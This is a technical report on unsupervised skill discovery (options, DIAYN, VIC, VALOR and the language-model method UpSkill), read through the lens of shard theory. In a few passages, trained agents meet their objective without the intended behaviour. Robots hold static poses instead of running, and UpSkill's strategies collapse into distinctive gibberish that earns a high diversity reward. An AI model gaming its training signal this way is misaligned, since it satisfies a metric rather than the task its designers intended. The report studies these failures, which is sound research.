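# Unsupervised skill discovery and skill libraries in learned agents

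## Skills, options and shards

In unsupervised skill discovery, an agent learns reusable behaviours without being told which ones to learn. Much of this work uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, usually with simulated robots that practise running, hopping or turning before they have a task. Some agents built on large language models also collect reusable skills. Voyager, for example, plays the video game Minecraft by writing short programs. It saves the ones that work in what researchers call a skill library and reuses them when they fit a new task.

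An agent that can already walk can search a building by trying different walks instead of individual muscle movements, and it can reuse the skill in the next building. In *Discovering Temporal Structure*, Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) survey methods for learning such skills. The benefits they list include better exploration, better transfer between tasks, and easier credit assignment, which means working out which earlier decision produced a later result. They also warn that finding reusable structure can take more experience and computation than learning a single task directly. Learning skills first saves effort overall only if the agent uses them often enough.

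Shard theory, a research programme, holds that a trained agent's values consist of many separate computations, each of which activates in certain situations and pushes behaviour in a certain direction. A skill that an agent discovered for itself looks somewhat like one of these computations, but it may equally be just an ability that some other part of the agent uses.

### States, actions, policies and rewards

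A standard test body in this field is a four-legged simulated robot called the ant. The documentation page *Ant* in Gymnasium, a collection of practice environments for reinforcement learning, describes a torso and jointed legs with eight hinges in all. The learner receives a description of the situation, the **state**, twenty times per simulated second and responds each time with an **action**. Of the state's 105 numbers, 27 give the torso's height and orientation, the joint angles and the velocities of all these parts, and the other 78 give the external forces on the body. The action consists of eight numbers between −1 and 1, one torque for each hinge.

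A **policy** is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in every state. In the work discussed here, the policy is usually a neural network, and learning means adjusting its weights.

The **reward**, a number that the environment returns after each action, drives the adjustment. At each step, the ant gets 1 point if its torso is between 0.2 and 1.0 metres off the ground, plus its forward speed in metres per second. It loses half the sum of its squared torques and a small amount for hard contacts. This formula doesn't describe a gait, so the learner has to find one. If the ant moves forward at 2 metres per second with all eight torques at 0.5, the squared torques add up to 8 × 0.25 = 2. The torque penalty is then 1, and the reward is 1 + 2 − 1 = 2, less the contact penalty. An ant that stands still with slack joints gets about 1.

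A learner that maximized only the reward at the next step would never learn to stride, because the first movements of a stride may take effort and gain no ground. The objective is therefore the expected sum of all future rewards, with later ones discounted, as defined in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999). Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a factor γ between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead, which is five seconds for the ant, counts for 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, of its full value.

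The reward is not one of the ant's 105 inputs. It shapes the policy's weights during training, and the trained policy runs without it. One therefore cannot infer from the reward formula what a trained network is disposed to pursue, and shard theory starts from this gap between the reward and what the network pursues. Skill discovery widens the gap by removing the task reward. The method instead computes its own training signal, a **pseudo-reward**, which might, for instance, be high whenever the ant does something that distinguishes one behaviour from another.

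### Options

The ant's policy decides everything twenty times a second. People do not plan at that grain, and in 1999 Sutton and colleagues asked for the smallest addition to reinforcement learning that would let an agent choose among longer courses of action. Their answer was the **option**, which has three components:

- an initiation set, the states in which the agent may take the option;
- a policy, which picks the actions while the option runs;
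- a termination condition, which gives for each state the probability that the option stops on arriving there.

"Between MDPs and semi-MDPs" gives the example of an option for opening a door. The initiation set contains the states in which a door is present. The policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it. The termination condition is met when the door has opened.

Once the agent takes an option, the option's policy picks an action and the world moves to a new state. The option then either stops, with the probability that its termination condition assigns to that state, or continues with another action. If that probability is 0.1 in every state, the option lasts ten steps on average. A simple option of this kind depends only on the current state, so it cannot stop after a set time. Sutton and colleagues allow for time limits by including a wider class of options, whose decisions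 may depend on everything that has happened since the option began. They also treat an ordinary action as an option that lasts exactly one step, which lets an agent choose between single actions and longer options by the same procedure.

A separate policy over options, here called the **higher-level controller**, uses the current state to select one of the available options, waits until it stops, and selects again. This separation matters for the comparison with shards because an initiation set only determines where an option is available. Standing in front of a door makes the door-opening option available, but how often the agent takes it depends on the controller, which is trained on the task reward.

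### Skills and skill codes

Klissarov and colleagues observe that the literature has mostly used "skill" informally, for any behaviour extended in time, and that recent papers also use it for the label that identifies a behaviour. In this report, a **skill** is a reusable behaviour, represented either as a policy conditioned on a skill code or as a stored program or instruction text.

A designer could train one network for each behaviour, but it is more efficient to train a single network with an extra input, the **skill code** z. The policy π(a | s, z) then gives the probability of an action a given both the state s and the code z. With the code at 1 the ant might trot to the left, and with the code at 2 the same weights, in the same state, might send it to the right. *Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018), whose method is usually called DIAYN, defines a skill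 as the policy that results from holding z fixed. During discovery, DIAYN draws a code at random from the **code distribution**, p(z), at the start of each episode (one run of the simulation), and the ant acts on that code until the episode ends.

Such a skill is an option with a policy but almost no conditions on where it starts or when it stops. Klissarov and colleagues treat z as an identifier that names an option, and they note that many methods let every option start in any state and stop after a fixed number of steps. The skill therefore contains no information about where it would be appropriate, so the designer or a higher-level controller trained later has to supply it.

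### Entropy and mutual information

At the start of training, a skill code is an extra input with no learned effect on the network's behavior. Many discovery methods train the network to behave differently for different codes by rewarding a statistical link between the code and what the ant does. They usually measure this link with mutual information.

It rests on **entropy**, a measure of uncertainty. For a code with distribution p(z) the entropy is

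H(Z) = −Σ p(z) ln p(z),

where the sum runs over all the codes. Because the formula uses the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat. If a coin toss decides between code 1 and code 2, the entropy is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5) = ln 2, or 0.693 nats. If the program always draws code 1, there is nothing to be uncertain about and the entropy is zero.

Now let an observer who has not seen the coin watch where the ant ends up, on the left or on the right. Call this observation S. The uncertainty about the code that remains on average after the observation is the conditional entropy H(Z | S), and the **mutual information** is the amount that the observation removed:

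I(S; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | S).

Suppose that skill 1 ends on the left nine times out of ten and skill 2 ends on the right nine times out of ten. On seeing the ant on the left, the observer gives code 1 a probability of 0.9. The remaining uncertainty is −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.325 nats, so the mutual information is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats. The same calculation for other degrees of reliability gives these values:

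| How often each skill ends on its own side | Remaining uncertainty H(Z \| S), in nats | Mutual information I(S; Z), in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.562 | 0.131 |
| 90% | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| 99% | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.693 |

With two equally likely codes, raising accuracy from chance to 75 per cent adds only 0.131 nats of information, while raising it from 90 to 100 per cent adds 0.325. A learner that maximises this information therefore has a strong incentive to keep making its skills easier to recognise well after a casual viewer would call them distinct. An observation cannot remove more uncertainty than there was, so the maximum is ln 2 here and ln 50, about 3.91 nats, for fifty equally likely codes.

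The formula does not include distance. If two skills always stop on opposite sides of a line and the observer can tell the sides apart, they score the full 0.693 nats whether they stop one centimetre or ten metres from the line. Eysenbach and colleagues note that a slight difference in states can make skills distinguishable without making them meaningfully diverse.

The result also depends on what the observation includes. In the example, the observer sees which side the ant is on, but Gymnasium omits the torso's horizontal position from the 105 numbers by default. Two ants in the same pose in opposite corners then have the same state, so a learner restricted to that state can't get credit for the difference.

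### Shards, subshards and bidding

Shard theory started as an account of human values. In *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner (2022) define a **shard** as the contextually activated computations that grew out of similar past reinforcement and that influence decisions. Their example is a baby with a juice pouch. Sugar on the tongue activates innate reward circuitry, which strengthens the computations that had just led to drinking. At first, this produces little more than a reflex to grab a pouch that is in front of the baby. Later rewards strengthen other computations that get the baby to juice from less convenient starting points. Together, these computations form the juice-shard. Each component is a **subshard**, which can be as simple as a single if-then rule, such as the grabbing reflex.

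**Bidding** is Pope and Turner's term for the way a shard influences a decision. Once the baby can partly foresee the results of its actions, several shards may be active at once and favour different plans, but the baby cannot follow them all. An active juice-shard fires in the way that used to make juice-getting plans more likely, which Pope and Turner describe as bidding for the plans that the baby expects to end in juice. The shard may also bid against plans that do not end in juice. Pope and Turner deny that shards are full subagents, and a bid need not involve any deliberation inside the shard.

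Other writers applied the idea to artificial networks. Udell (2022), in *Shard Theory: An Overview*, applies it to agents trained by deep reinforcement learning and identifies shards with subcircuits of the network. In this account, the simplest shards respond to a particular input with a fixed sequence of movements and do not plan. Udell thinks large shards can usefully be modelled as parties to a negotiation. This makes them much more like subagents than Pope and Turner's wording does, and would need correspondingly more evidence. Udell expects that the programme will probably not work out.

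The word "context" means different things in shard theory and in *Variational Option Discovery Algorithms* (Achiam, Edwards and colleagues, 2018). In shard theory, the **context** that activates a shard is the situation as the agent represents it internally, such as a pouch in view or the thought of one. The 2018 paper presents VALOR, a skill-discovery method in which the policy receives a "context" that is a random vector, drawn at the start of an episode and then left unchanged. This report calls that vector a skill code. It has no meaning before training and contains no information about the surroundings, so a VALOR policy that responds to it gives no evidence of contextual activation in Pope and Turner's sense.

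### Competence and motive

A **competence** is an ability that improves how an agent carries out a course of action without favouring that course, while a **motivational unit** is a part of the agent that changes which course it takes. An agent can have one without the other. For example, a locksmith can know how to open a door but have no wish to go through it, while a toddler may badly want to get into the next room but be unable to work the handle.

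A discovered skill appears to be a competence. During discovery, a random draw determines which skill the ant performs, regardless of its surroundings, and later a controller chooses. The door-opening skill is a tool, and it can fail even at opening doors. Klissarov and colleagues imagine a stuck door that needs an unusual push and jiggle, which a rigid, ready-made skill fails to open.

The low bar for counting as a subshard complicates this. The door-opening policy surely contains computations such as "if the hand is on the knob, turn it". Training strengthened them because they led to reinforcement, they activate in particular states, and they affect what the agent does next. Individually, they look much like the baby's grabbing reflex. But they run only after something else has selected the skill, whereas the sight of a pouch is enough to trigger the grabbing. If that difference is what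 matters, the process that selects skills is the place to look for motives, and a skill would count as a motivational unit only if the situation itself can trigger it against competing actions.

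## Learning skills by making them distinguishable

A learner without a task still needs a signal that separates better behaviour from worse. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (VIC; Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) supplies one by giving a skill a high reward if an observer can tell from its final state which skill the agent was performing. DIAYN developed the idea two years later, and by 2026 it had been applied to language models.

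### Inferring the skill from its final state

At the start of a VIC episode, the program draws a skill code z, and the agent follows it until the skill ends. A second network, the **discriminator**, uses the final state to assign a probability to each possible code. The reward is ln q − ln p, where q is the discriminator's probability for the true code and p is the probability with which the program drew it. The policy learns to increase this reward, and the discriminator learns to predict the true code. The program also shifts the code distribution toward codes that earn higher rewards.

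Gregor and colleagues motivate that last adjustment with an example of three skills. Skill 1 always ends in one state, while skills 2 and 3 both end in another. An observer can tell only two outcomes apart, so the mutual information reaches its maximum of ln 2, or 0.693 nats, when the program chooses skill 1 half the time. If it chose all three skills equally often, the mutual information would be 0.637 nats.

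In their first experiment, though, they kept the distribution uniform. An agent on a grid had 30 codes and could step in four directions or stay put. After each step, there was a 20 per cent chance of a push in a random direction. Each skill had a 5 per cent chance of stopping at every step, so it lasted 20 steps on average. After training, the codes led the agent to different, compact areas of the grid.

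This method worked with a simple linear learner but failed with neural networks. Gregor and colleagues got it to work by freezing the reward while the policy learned, then freezing the policy while the reward was updated, but with a continuous range of codes only some runs succeeded. They also found that the method explores poorly. When the agent reaches a new state, the discriminator has not been trained on it and probably predicts the wrong code, so the reward is low and the policy learns to avoid that state.

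Their second version drops the separate code and infers the agent's individual actions from the final observation. It trained well enough to show why a skill should be a policy rather than a fixed list of moves. On a noisy 25-by-25 grid with four rooms, agents that reacted to their surroundings could reach about 46 distinguishable end states, while agents that committed to their moves in advance could reach about 5. *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* (2020) later showed that this version's reward is biased in environments that involve chance, so training settles on inferior solutions.

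### DIAYN's objective

DIAYN applies the discriminator to every state the agent visits, which gives the policy feedback at each step and not just at the end. Eysenbach and colleagues wanted the skill to determine which states the agent visits. They wanted an observer to recognise it from those states and not from the actions, since nobody watching a robot arm can see how hard it grips a cup that doesn't move. Finally, they wanted the agent to act as randomly as possible. With S for the state, Z for the code and A for the action, they maximise

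F = I(S; Z) − I(A; Z | S) + H[A | S].

Here I(S; Z) is H[Z] − H[Z | S], as before. The term I(A; Z | S) is whatever the action would add about the code for an observer who already knows the state, and DIAYN subtracts it. H[A | S] is the uncertainty about the action for someone who knows the state but not the code. The subtracted term expands in the same way:

I(A; Z | S) = H[A | S] − H[A | S, Z].

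On substitution, H[A | S] appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign and drops out:

F = H[Z] − H[Z | S] + H[A | S, Z].

H[Z] is largest when all codes are equally likely. Subtracting H[Z | S] favours skills whose code is easy to infer from the state. H[A | S, Z] favours actions that remain unpredictable even when the state and code are known.

The demand for random actions conflicts with the demand for recognisable states, because a robot that moves at random tends to stray into states typical of another skill. A skill can meet both demands if it operates far enough from the others that a stray step does not reach their states. Eysenbach and colleagues gave the term rewarding random actions a weight of 0.1. When they varied the weight for a point moving around a box, a low value produced skills that travelled far in different directions but left large areas unvisited. A higher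 value spread the skills over more of the box, and a still higher one made them hard to tell apart.

H[Z | S] is the awkward term to compute. It depends on p(z | s), the true probability of each code given the state, and finding that means averaging over everything that every skill might do. DIAYN uses the discriminator's estimate q(z | s) instead. Because −H[Z | S] is the average of ln p(z | s), the substitution changes the objective by

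E[ln p(z | s)] − E[ln q(z | s)] = E[KL(p(· | s) ‖ q(· | s))] ≥ 0.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution departs from another. It is zero when the two agree and otherwise positive, so the objective computed with q is a lower bound on the true objective. VIC relies on the same step.

In the earlier example, two skills each end on their own side nine times out of ten, so the final side carries 0.368 nats of information about the skill. If the discriminator gives the likelier code a probability of 0.7 instead of 0.9, the estimate falls to 0.252 nats. If it is overconfident and gives 0.99, the estimate is 0.224 nats. Errors in the discriminator therefore understate the information on average, and training it better closes the gap.

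### The training loop and the pseudo-reward

Training repeats five steps:

1. The program draws a code z from p(z), which gives every code the same probability.
2. The robot follows the policy π(a | s, z) for an episode of at most 1,000 steps, with z unchanged.
3. At each step, the discriminator receives the state, and the program computes the pseudo-reward ln q(z | s) − ln p(z).
4. A reinforcement-learning algorithm called soft actor-critic adjusts the policy to earn more pseudo-reward. It also favours random action, which takes care of H[A | S, Z].
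5. The discriminator's weights change so that it gives a higher probability to the true code.

Suppose there are four codes, each with a probability of 0.25, and the ant is performing skill 3. If the discriminator gives code 3 a probability of 0.9 in some state, the pseudo-reward is ln 0.9 − ln 0.25, or about 1.28. If the probability is 0.25, the discriminator is doing no better than a blind guess, and the pseudo-reward is 0. If it is 0.05, the state is more typical of another skill, and the pseudo-reward is about −1.61. The pseudo-reward for a step can't exceed ln 4, or about 1.39, but it has no lower limit.

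Skills may still share states on the way to somewhere better. In one test, the agent started in a narrow hallway that opened into a large room. The hallway paid little because every skill looked alike there, but the learner maximises the total over the episode, and the skills left the hallway and spread out in the room. (VALOR's decoder, by contrast, judges the trajectory as a whole.)

### Two skills on a grid

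For a simple enough world, one can work out the ideal result by hand. Eysenbach and colleagues take a square grid of N by N cells and two skills, and assume episodes long enough for each skill to cover its territory evenly. On a 4-by-4 grid, one optimum for recognisability looks like this, with each cell showing the skill that visits it:

```
1 1 1 1
1 1 1 1
2 2 2 2
2 2 2 2
```

The code can be identified from any cell, so H[Z | S] is 0 and H[Z] − H[Z | S] equals ln 2, the maximum for two codes. A split into left and right halves gives the same value, as would any other pair of skills that share no cells.

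The action term separates these solutions. Inside its own half, the agent can step in all four directions with equal probability, which gives the maximum of ln 4 nats. Along the border, it has to avoid stepping across. Eysenbach and colleagues calculate an average of ln 4 × (1 − 1/(2N)), so the border lowers the average by 0.17 nats on a 4-by-4 grid and by 0.007 on a 100-by-100 grid. Longer borders reduce it more, so the objective favours a cut parallel to the short sides on a rectangular floor and a boundary at the doorway between two rooms.

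### Why the code distribution stays fixed

VIC's learned code distribution can leave most skills with too little training, although it looked better than a uniform draw in the three-skill example. Eysenbach and colleagues show that, for a given set of skills, the best distribution makes each code's probability proportional to exp(ℓ), where ℓ is the average of ln q(z | s) over the states that the skill visits.

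Suppose four codes are equally likely at first, and the discriminator typically gives the first a probability of 0.9 when it is in use and each of the others 0.3 when that code is in use. The updated distribution draws the first code half the time and each of the others one time in six. The first skill then gets three times as much practice as any other, which makes it easier to recognise and raises its probability again at the next update. Eysenbach and colleagues call this the Matthew effect, the sociologist Robert Merton's term for the tendency of scientists who already have recognition to receive more of it.

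"Diversity Is All You Need" (DIAYN) tracks the effective number of skills, exp(H[Z]), which is 50 for fifty equally likely codes. When the program learned p(z), the distribution over codes, this number fell about tenfold. With a fixed distribution it stays at 50 by construction. Another test used the discriminator to pick the skill that best matched a recorded trajectory. Over 600 recordings, all made with a separately trained copy of DIAYN, skills from a fixed distribution came closer to the recording than skills from a learned one.

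In both experiments, Eysenbach and colleagues modified their own program to learn p(z) rather than running the original VIC. Gregor and colleagues had kept p(z) uniform in their 30-code experiment. The evidence therefore counts against learning p(z), but it doesn't show that collapse occurred in VIC's published results.

Drawing skills uniformly can also be a disadvantage. If the agent has three equally likely codes but can reach only two end states, the codes can't divide evenly between them. A continuous code avoids this problem because the policy can assign half its range to each state. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) shows that, with continuous codes, a fixed uniform distribution loses nothing, since the policy can reproduce any other distribution by relabelling its skills.

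Fixing p(z) also removes the only part of VIC that could adapt the choice of skill to the situation. VIC's code distribution depends on the starting state, so the program can learn to draw different skills in different places. Božić, Tadić and Nikolić (2022), in *Intrinsically motivated option learning*, object that without this dependence DIAYN has no reasonable way to combine options. However, VIC's distribution was already a weak candidate for a motive, because it favours skills with recognisable outcomes whether or not the agent has any use for those outcomes.

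### The incentive to keep the episode going

The term −ln p(z) is constant because p(z) never changes, but it still matters because the robot can affect how long the episode lasts. Without it, the pseudo-reward is ln q(z | s), which is never above zero. Further steps can then only lower the total reward, so the best policy is to end the episode as soon as possible, for instance by falling over.

With the constant included, the agent receives a positive reward in every state where the discriminator beats chance. If there are four codes and q stays at 0.9, the total reward over a full episode of 1,000 steps, before discounting, is about −105 without the constant and +1,281 with it. Eysenbach and colleagues note that the constant encourages the agent to stay alive, and that one can remove it for tasks such as mountain car, where the agent should finish quickly. A hopper trained with the constant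 may keep its balance for the whole episode even though no designer rewarded balance. This behavior would come from the training signal, and the trained network need not represent survival as a goal.

How much the incentive achieves depends on what ends an episode. In the standard hopper environment, an episode ends when the robot, which has one leg and three hinges, topples. Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024), in *Can we hop in general?*, trained DIAYN on another version, which runs for 1,000 steps whether the robot is upright or not. In the skills they show, the robot doesn't hop. It moves straight into a pose and holds it, and a different pose for each code is enough for the discriminator to tell the codes apart. The second hopper also has an extra joint, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the episode rule, but it does show that the hopping depended partly on the environment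 as well as on the objective.

### What the robots learned

In Eysenbach and colleagues' experiments, the standard hopper learned to balance, hop forwards and backwards, and dive. The half cheetah, a two-dimensional robot with one front leg and one hind leg, learned to run in both directions at various speeds, do flips and fall over. The ant learned to jump and to walk along many curves, but never in a straight line.

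They then scored each skill with the robot's usual task reward, which they had not used in training. Some hopper skills stood or hopped for the whole episode and scored at least 1,000, compared with 1,000 to 3,000 for standard algorithms trained directly on the task. Other hopper skills fell over immediately and scored less than 100. No ant skill scored above 1,000, which is roughly what the ant gets for doing nothing for 1,000 steps, because walking in curves incurs a torque penalty and gains little forward speed.

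Božić and colleagues repeated the experiments with the original settings and got mixed results. Most of the 50 hopper skills worked, including confident strides and tiptoeing on the spot, as did the skills for two simpler control problems, the inverted pendulum and mountain car. The ant experiment failed. None of the 50 half-cheetah skills produced running. The robot held static poses, sometimes on its back, even though the discriminator's low error indicated that training had met its objective. The half cheetah's episode doesn't end when the robot falls, so lying on its back in a recognisable way earns as much reward as running. The original half-cheetah results are therefore less secure than the hopper results. *SUSD*, a conference paper from 2026, treats the tendency towards simple, static skills as general to methods based on mutual information.

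To test whether such skills speed up later learning, Eysenbach and colleagues took the skill with the highest task reward for each of the three robots and continued training it on that reward. Averaged over five random seeds, these learners improved faster on all three robots than learners that started from random weights. The comparison leaves out the steps spent on discovery, on the assumption that practice without a task reward need not be counted or can be spread over many tasks. The researchers also used the task reward beforehand to choose which skill to train further.

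*URLB* (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021), a broader comparison, tested eight methods with the same learning algorithm on twelve tasks, with ten seeds each. Every agent practised for 2 million steps without a task reward and then had 100,000 steps on the task. As a group, DIAYN and two other methods that learn explicit skills did much worse than methods that reward surprising or varied observations. Laskin and colleagues suspect that the skill codes were too small.

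### From robots to language models

When a language model can attempt a question several times, later attempts are wasted if they repeat the first one's mistake. Training on correct answers alone tends to cause this repetition because it concentrates the model on its most successful kind of response. *UpSkill* (Shah, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses skill codes to make the attempts more varied, an idea first presented in *Structured Response Diversity with Mutual Information* (2025).

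With five strategies, pass@1 is the average success rate of a single strategy, and pass@5 is the chance that at least one of the five is right. Diversity can raise the chance of at least one success without raising the average. If two strategies each solve a problem half the time and their attempts are independent, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. If one instead solves it 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent, the average is still 50 per cent, but the probability of at least one success rises to 1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.91.

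UpSkill puts the code into the prompt as the word "Strategy" followed by a number from 1 to 5. During training the program draws the number at random, and afterwards it runs the prompt once with each number. As with DIAYN, the question does not affect which skill runs.

A language model gives an explicit probability to each token, or word fragment, that it writes, so UpSkill needs no separate discriminator. For question x, strategy z and answer tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the reward is

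r = Σₜ ln [ p(yₜ | x, z, y₍<t₎) / p̄(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎) ],

where y₍<t₎ stands for the tokens already written and p̄ is the average of the token's probability under all five strategies. If a token has a probability of 0.8 under the current strategy and 0.05 under each of the other four, the average is 0.2 and the token earns ln 4, or 1.39.

Shah and colleagues describe this reward as an estimate of the mutual information between strategy and answer, but it can be much larger than that. Once an opening word has revealed the strategy, later words can add no information about it. The reward still counts them, because p̄ weights the five strategies equally at every token. With five equally likely strategies, the mutual information is at most ln 5, or 1.61 nats, yet in two of the Qwen runs the recorded reward averaged about 8 near the end of training. The reward is better understood as an incentive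 to stay distinctive throughout the answer.

The full training signal adds a reward for correct answers and, in some runs, a penalty for departing from the original model. The learning algorithm, GRPO, generates a group of answers to the same question and reinforces those that score better than the rest.

Shah and colleagues first trained a very small network on a puzzle. Given three digits, it had to combine two of them with an arithmetic operator to make the third. With the correctness reward alone, all strategies converged on the same answers, and pass@1 and pass@5 both ended at 79.3 per cent. With the extra reward, pass@5 rose to 89.7 per cent but pass@1 fell to 39.0 per cent. The strategies had specialised, and one used only division and remainders with large digits. When the researchers added the penalty for departing from the starting network, pass@5 rose above 92 per cent without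 the extra reward, and including that reward no longer helped. The extra reward still helped a weaker network given half as much preliminary training.

The main test used GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems, with 2,000 problems for training and 500 for testing. The table shows the run with the best pass@5 in each condition.

| Model | Original, pass@1 / pass@5 | Correctness reward only | Correctness and mutual-information reward |
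|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 53.4% / 86.0% | 58.5% / 89.8% | 64.7% / 93.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 77.0% / 90.4% | 84.2% / 93.2% | 78.0% / 94.0% |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 31.2% / 70.4% | 36.2% / 75.6% | 20.4% / 60.6% |

The extra reward improved both measures for Qwen, and raised pass@5 to 91.2 per cent even without a correctness reward. The evidence for Llama is weaker. Shah and colleagues report an average gain of about 3 points in pass@5 for both models, but the difference between Llama's best runs is 0.8 points, or four problems out of 500, and pass@1 is 6 points lower than with correctness training alone. They also left out runs that collapsed during training. Of the four settings tried with the extra reward, three survived for Qwen and one for each of the other models. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems not used in training, the extra reward brought no general gain, and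 the Llama model did worse than before any training.

The strategies were often distinguishable without being different ways to solve a problem. In one Llama model, strategy 2 gave clean step-by-step solutions, strategy 3 restated the problem first, strategy 4 was long-winded, and strategy 1 was chaotic and right only 54.6 per cent of the time. In one Qwen model, some strategies answered in Spanish, in Chinese or in programming syntax. Shah and colleagues' proof linking gains in pass@k to mutual information assumes that strategies whose answers differ more also differ more in success rate. A change of language alone need not change the success rate.

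A common cause of collapse was that each strategy settled on its own kind of gibberish. This made the strategies easy to tell apart, which earned a high mutual-information reward, but correctness fell sharply. The small R1 model was especially prone to repeating a word or phrase endlessly. Training it on the mutual-information reward together with the penalty for moving away from the original model prevented the collapse, and its pass@5 rose 0.8 points to 71.2 per cent.

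## Recognising a skill from its whole trajectory

Suppose one skill moves a point clockwise round a square and another moves it anticlockwise, both starting and finishing at the same corner. VIC's discriminator receives only the final state, so it can't distinguish them. DIAYN's discriminator uses one state at a time, which doesn't help if states record only position, because both skills pass through the same positions. VALOR, the 2018 method of Achiam and colleagues, uses the **trajectory**, the whole course of an episode, so it can distinguish skills by the order of events.

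### From code to trajectory and back

VALOR draws and holds its skill codes as DIAYN does, but its discriminator, the **decoder**, uses the whole trajectory τ to assign a probability P_D(z | τ) to each code. Policy and decoder both train to raise the probability of the true code. Strouse, Baumli and colleagues (2021), in *Learning more skills through optimistic exploration*, describe this kind of training as a cooperative communication game in which the trajectory is the message. The objective is to maximise

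E[ln P_D(z | τ)] + β H(π | z),

where the average runs over codes and trajectories. H(π | z) is the entropy of the policy's actions, summed over the episode, and β, set to 0.001 in the experiments, is the weight on acting randomly.

Rewarding the whole trajectory makes learning harder because the best next action may depend on what the agent has already done, which the current state may not show. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning By Discovering Intrinsic Options*, Zhang, Yu and Xu (2021) therefore argue that such a reward requires a policy with access to the history. Achiam and colleagues used a recurrent network, which carries information from step to step.

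### The match with an autoencoder

An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which turns data such as an image into an internal description, and a decoder, which reconstructs the data from it. In a variational autoencoder, the encoder produces a probability distribution over descriptions, and training penalises that distribution for departing from a fixed reference. With x for the data and y for the description, the version with an adjustable penalty maximises

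E[ln p(x | y)] − β KL(q(y | x) ‖ p(y)).

Each part has a counterpart in VALOR:

| Variational autoencoder | VALOR |
|---|---|
| Data x | Skill code z |
| Description y | Trajectory τ |
| Encoder q(y \| x) | Policy and environment together |
| Decoder p(x \| y) | Decoder P_D(z \| τ) |
| Reference distribution p(y) | Trajectories of a policy that acts uniformly at random |
| Penalty for departing from the reference | Bonus for random action |

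The last row needs a short proof. A trajectory's probability is the product of the probability of its starting state, the policy's probabilities for the actions, and the environment's probabilities for the states that follow. A uniformly random policy π₀ faces the same starting states and the same environment, so those factors cancel when one probability is divided by the other. Only the action probabilities remain:

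KL = E[Σₜ (ln π(aₜ | sₜ, z) − ln π₀(aₜ | sₜ))] = −H(π | z) + constant.

With four possible moves and ten steps, the constant is 10 ln 4, or 13.9 nats. A policy that always makes the same move has zero entropy and a divergence of 13.9 nats, and for a fully random policy the two values are swapped. Each extra nat of entropy lowers the divergence by one nat, so the entropy bonus and the divergence penalty are equivalent as long as every episode has the same length.

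Most trajectory autoencoders compress a trajectory into a code and then reconstruct the trajectory from it. VALOR reverses this order. In *Unsupervised Skill Discovery with Bottleneck Option Learning*, Kim, Park and Kim (2021) argue that the reversal loses a benefit of variational autoencoders, which can encourage each component of the code to control a separate feature of the behaviour.

VIC and DIAYN follow from the same objective with different decoders. If β is zero and the decoder uses only the final state, so that ln P_D(z | τ) becomes ln P_D(z | s_T), the result is VIC as Gregor and colleagues ran it in their 30-code experiment. If the decoder sums a separate score for each state, Σₜ ln P_D(z | sₜ), the result is DIAYN without the constant −ln p(z) in its pseudo-reward. That constant matters only when the agent can change the length of the episode. Achiam and colleagues gave the ant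 a small penalty for falling over instead of ending the episode, so its training signal included some hand-written reward.

### What the decoder receives

VALOR's decoder never receives the actions. If it did, an ant could signal its code through small differences in torque without affecting its surroundings. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that this danger depends on the setting. They compared six kinds of discriminator input on four robot tasks with rare rewards, and two of the three best included actions. However, their skills were short, and a controller trained on the task reward chose among them throughout training. VALOR has no task reward to favour useful skills over ones that only signal the code.

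The decoder also receives only 11 observations, equally spaced over the episode, or 25 steps apart in a 250-step training episode. This saves computation and hides fast jitter, which could carry a lot of information about the code. A recurrent network processes the observations in both directions so that the beginning and end of the trajectory have equal weight.

Finally, the decoder receives only the ten changes between successive observations, not the states themselves. For the point on the square, the anticlockwise changes might be east, north, west, south, and the clockwise ones north, east, south, west. Both lists contain the same four changes, so only their order separates the skills. The same circuit in another part of the room gives the same list, but going to a fixed location X requires moving east from one side and west from the other. The design therefore favours "move in a circle"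 over "go to X".

A robot that never moves gives the decoder ten zeros whatever its pose, which Achiam and colleagues intended as pressure to move. This helps to exclude the static poses that Božić and colleagues obtained when they ran DIAYN on the half cheetah. But if every episode starts in roughly the same pose, a robot can drop into a new pose within the first 25 steps and hold it. The first change then identifies the pose, and the other nine are zeros. The ten changes also add up to the total displacement, so from a common starting point the decoder can still infer the destination, and "go to X" remains a possible solution.

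Adding information about the start doesn't solve the problem alone. In *Relative Variational Intrinsic Control*, Baumli, Warde-Farley and colleagues (2020) gave VIC's discriminator both the first and the last state. On a simulated arm with two joints, each skill still moved the arm to the same final position from every start. Once the final state identifies the skill, the starting state adds no information, and the discriminator learns not to use it. Their own method trains a second discriminator on the final state alone and lowers the policy's reward when that discriminator identifies the skill. The resulting skills turned the joints by a certain amount from wherever the arm began.

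### Adding codes gradually

With 64 codes and 1,000 trajectories in each round of training, a code gets about 16 trajectories. With two codes it gets 500. Achiam and colleagues found that all three methods trained poorly with many codes, so they began with a small number K and increased it whenever the decoder was confident enough:

K ← min(int(1.5K + 1), K_max).

Here "int" drops any fraction. Starting from two codes with a maximum of 64, the sequence is

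2 → 4 → 7 → 11 → 17 → 26 → 40 → 61 → 64.

At K = 7, the formula gives 11.5, which rounds down to 11. At K = 61 it gives 92, which exceeds the maximum, so K becomes 64. K increases each time the average of ln P_D reaches roughly ln 0.86, or −0.15, a threshold that Achiam and colleagues call fairly arbitrary. Reaching this threshold guarantees about 0.54 nats of mutual information between code and trajectory with two codes, and about 4.01 nats with 64.

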